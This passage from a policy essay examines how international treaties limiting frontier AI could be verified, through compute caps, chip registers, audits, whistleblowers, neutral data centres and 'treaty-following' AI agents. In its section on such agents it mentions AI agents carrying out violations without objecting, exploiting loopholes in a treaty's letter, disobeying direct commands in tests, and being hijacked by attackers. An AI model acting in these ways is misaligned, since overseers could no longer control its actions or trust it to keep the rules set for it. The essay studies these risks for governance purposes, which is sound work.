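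Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. During training, the developer saves copies of the model and records which data it used between copies. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If a repeated interval produces the same model, the record is probably genuine. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals and inspectors recognised every false one they repeated, repeating 50 intervals would expose the fraud about 92 percent of the time. But these methods still need research, and Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

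Finally, inspectors could interview staff, and employees could report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering whistleblowers rewards, and asylum for them and their families. One American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Clear wording should help here too, because employees can only report a breach they recognise.

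*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, judging that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues rely on existing chips and new devices beside them, and assume that governments will make the effort.

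### Five duties and the evidence for each

The table applies these mechanisms to five kinds of duty. Its readiness column combines judgements from Harack and colleagues, Scher, Scher and Thiergart, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Duty | What a checker must observe | Likely mechanism | Readiness | What stays a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training size | How many chips ran, for how long and on what | Chip register, inspections, re-running parts of the training | Inspections now; the rest in a few years | Which runs count as one |
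| Ban on a capability | What the model can do when testers try hard | Joint tests in a secure facility | Basic tests soon; proof that a model lacks an ability is not possible now | How hard testers must try |
| Duty to test before release | That the developer ran the test, and on the model it later released | Auditors, secure records of the model | Auditors now; secure records partly available | Whether the test was good enough |
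| Restriction on deployment | Which models run on which chips, and for whom | Devices beside chips, automated review of use | A few years for data centres; poor prospects for weapons | Whether a use fits a permitted purpose |
| Ban on research | What researchers and AI systems are working on | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, automated code review | People-based methods now; automated ones need research | Whether a method is new and matters |

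If a model carries out a prohibited cyberattack in a test, it has the banned capability, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Inspectors could check a rule that names a test and a pass mark, but a model that passes might still be dangerous in a way the test misses. Baker and colleagues make the same point about technical rules in general, since proof that a developer met a rule doesn't show that the rule serves its purpose.

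A duty to test is easier to check because it concerns something the developer did. The main risk is that the developer tests one model and releases another. A cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from a file, can prevent this. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but in practice it won't match if anyone changes them. The developer would hand over the code for its model at the time of the test, and inspectors would compare it with the code for the released model. The treaty would have to either require the two models to be identical or specify how much a developer may alter a model before it needs a new test.

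To verify deployment, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to stop anyone taking a model out of its data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. This suits a treaty that limits where a model may run. It would help much less with AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies keep them secret. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on such weapons to be possible, even after five years of work.

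Research is the hardest to observe. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. People may be easier to track than chips, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, which would slow it without stopping it.

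The wording of the research ban affects how much inspectors must understand about the work they inspect. A ban on all new training would only require them to tell training apart from the use of finished models. Automated tools have identified training with 95 percent accuracy in data centres that cooperated, although nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. If the treaty banned only research that "significantly" increases capabilities, inspectors would have to work out the purpose and likely effect of each experiment. A broad ban can therefore be easier to verify than a narrow one, though it would stop a lot of harmless work.

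Drafters can also add an exact procedural duty to a vague substantive one. Scher describes a system in which high-risk organisations register their research plans before starting. Reviewers would still have to judge which plans to allow, and would sometimes get it wrong. But once they had approved or rejected a plan, an organisation that went against that decision would clearly be in breach, whether or not its work turned out to be dangerous. A treaty could also make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the refusal was meant to hide.

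### How a limit on chips supports a limit on training

The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training uses 40 percent of that. The 16 chips together then perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed they reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in about 18 days, and 10²⁴, where it bans training, in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, which match chips running at full speed. The limit on unregistered clusters therefore helps enforce the limit on training without inspectors having to know what every small set of chips is doing.

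This protection depends on keeping the sets separate and on finding the larger ones. About 80 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small, so parties would have to rely on chip registers, inspections and informants instead.

The compute cap in the agreement therefore affects which evidence is good enough. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellite images could give useful warning of a breach of a 10²⁷ cap, but a training run that breached a 10²⁴ cap could finish before anyone had studied them. Satellites will become less useful as training methods improve and the parties lower the cap to keep up.

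A lower cap also requires more complete records. The same 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the operator can account for 99 percent of this, the unexplained 1 percent is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a run that the MIRI draft bans. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the site could not exceed the cap in a year even if the operator kept no records. A treaty with a low cap should therefore specify how much computing an operator may leave unexplained, or inspectors and operators will argue about it at every site.

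### Showing enough without showing too much

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. Rivals seldom agree to arm less, though doing so would usually save them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it makes the inspected side less secure. No agreement is possible if detecting cheating requires more monitoring than a government can safely allow. The paper finds evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

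Frontier AI seems likely to fit their theory. A data centre may hold both a company's trade secrets and an intelligence agency's files, and an inspector who learned how a leading model worked could help a rival copy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or total capacity of a country's computing could reveal strategically valuable information.

Exact wording can reduce how much a party must reveal about the activities it declares. Inspectors need a reliable total to check a limit on FLOP, but to check that a developer took "appropriate measures", they may need to see the model's design, test results and intended uses, and then debate what that evidence shows.

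An exact rule also lets a computer do much of the checking. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. A developer would provide cryptographic commitments for its model, code and data when it used them. It would later send the encrypted files to the neutral centre, where a program would check that they matched the commitments and test them against the rule. The other side would see the result but not the files. This works only if programmers can turn the rule into a test. Nobody could write a program that decides whether measures were "appropriate", so people would have to inspect the files themselves.

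Exact wording helps much less with undeclared activities. A party that has to prove it did not exceed a cap must account for all its chips, including those its military uses for other purposes. The parties could exempt military sites, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there. The scope of the inspections matters most here. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons. Requiring this in a treaty may help more than redrafting the limit, because inspectors could then visit an AI site without learning much else.

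The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore depends on both the agreement's wording and the technology. A precise limit and a neutral data centre could allow governments to accept inspections that would otherwise reveal too much. But nobody has yet built such a centre, and governments would first have to trust its security against the world's best intelligence agencies.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

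*Treaty-Following AI* proposes another way to make inspections less intrusive. Governments would build their AI agents to follow all instructions except those that would violate a designated treaty. If each government could confirm that its rival's agents worked this way, it would have less need to monitor their actions.

The proposal addresses a weakness in relying on whistleblowers. Many officials would be reluctant to break a treaty, and some would report a violation. An AI agent that follows its government's orders regardless of the law would carry out a violation without objecting or reporting it, and it would have no career or reputation to lose. As AI systems take over more research and government work, fewer people may be in a position to notice a violation.

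Agents of this kind would need much clearer text than diplomats do. Diplomats can avoid raising a question of interpretation for years, but an agent must act or refuse when it receives an order. Suppose an official orders an agent to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the numerical draft from the first section, the agent refuses. Under the consultation draft, it has to decide whether the other parties must consent or only be notified. One government could train its agents to treat notification as enough, its rival could train its agents to require consent, and both could claim that their agents follow the treaty.

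*Treaty-Following AI* considers two remedies. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or the treaty could set its own rules and create a body to settle disputes. The Convention's rules would probably do little to resolve constructive ambiguity. A dispute body could choose one reading for everyone, if the parties were willing to accept its decision. The parties could also give agents from both countries the same list of hypothetical orders before signature, and rewrite any clause on which the agents disagreed. This would be an easy way to find hidden ambiguities, even if governments never relied on the agents for compliance.

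Exact text alone would not be enough, because an agent that followed only the letter of the treaty might look for loopholes. The proposal aims for agents that also respect a treaty's intent, so drafters would need to state the purpose of each numerical limit. They would then have to accept some uncertainty about how an agent weighs the purpose against the number.

A government would also have to prove that it was using treaty-following agents and not altered copies, which raises the same difficulties as verifying any other restriction on deployment. Today's agents are also not fully reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* reports tests in which leading models disobeyed direct commands, and it acknowledges that attackers could hijack an agent. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of work, developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that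 this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems. The proposal would therefore work better as a supplement to inspections than as a replacement, at least for limits on frontier AI itself.

### Agreeing on verification before definitions

Governments could start building a verification system before they agree on what to limit. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can test them. A chip register, trial inspections and a neutral data centre would help verify many limits.

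Starting work on verification equipment during negotiations could save years. Suppose the parties need three years to negotiate a limit and four years to build and install the equipment to check it. They would have a working rule after seven years if they did one after the other, but after four if they did both at once. The two governments behind the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did most of this work in turn, and the limit took more than sixteen years to enter into force.

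Governments may also have limited time to agree on definitions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that controls on chips depend on production staying concentrated in a few companies, and that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies. The most useful hardware could take up to eight years to develop and install, so governments that wait for a full set of definitions may no longer be able to get every chipmaker to cooperate.

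The parties would still need to agree on a few definitions at the start. A register requires an agreed meaning of "AI chip", and Harack and colleagues point out that some gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones. Defining an AI chip is still much easier than defining superintelligence, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and memory. Rivals could therefore agree on which chips to count even if they disagree about which systems are dangerous.

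A harder problem is that a government might open its data centres and get no restraint in return because the talks on limits then fail. Its rival would have learned a lot, and the government would have none of the benefit that might justify the disclosure in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The parties could reduce this risk by starting with civilian sites and with facts that satellites already reveal, such as the location of the largest data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment, and governments could run many of these at home before letting foreign inspectors in.

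The choice of equipment also depends partly on the eventual rule. A device that counts operations is very useful for verifying a limit on training but adds little to verifying a ban on a capability. Governments can therefore make considerable progress towards verifying chips and computation before they agree on a limit. Bans on capabilities or research need at least a working definition first, because without one, inspectors wouldn't know which test to run or which code to read.
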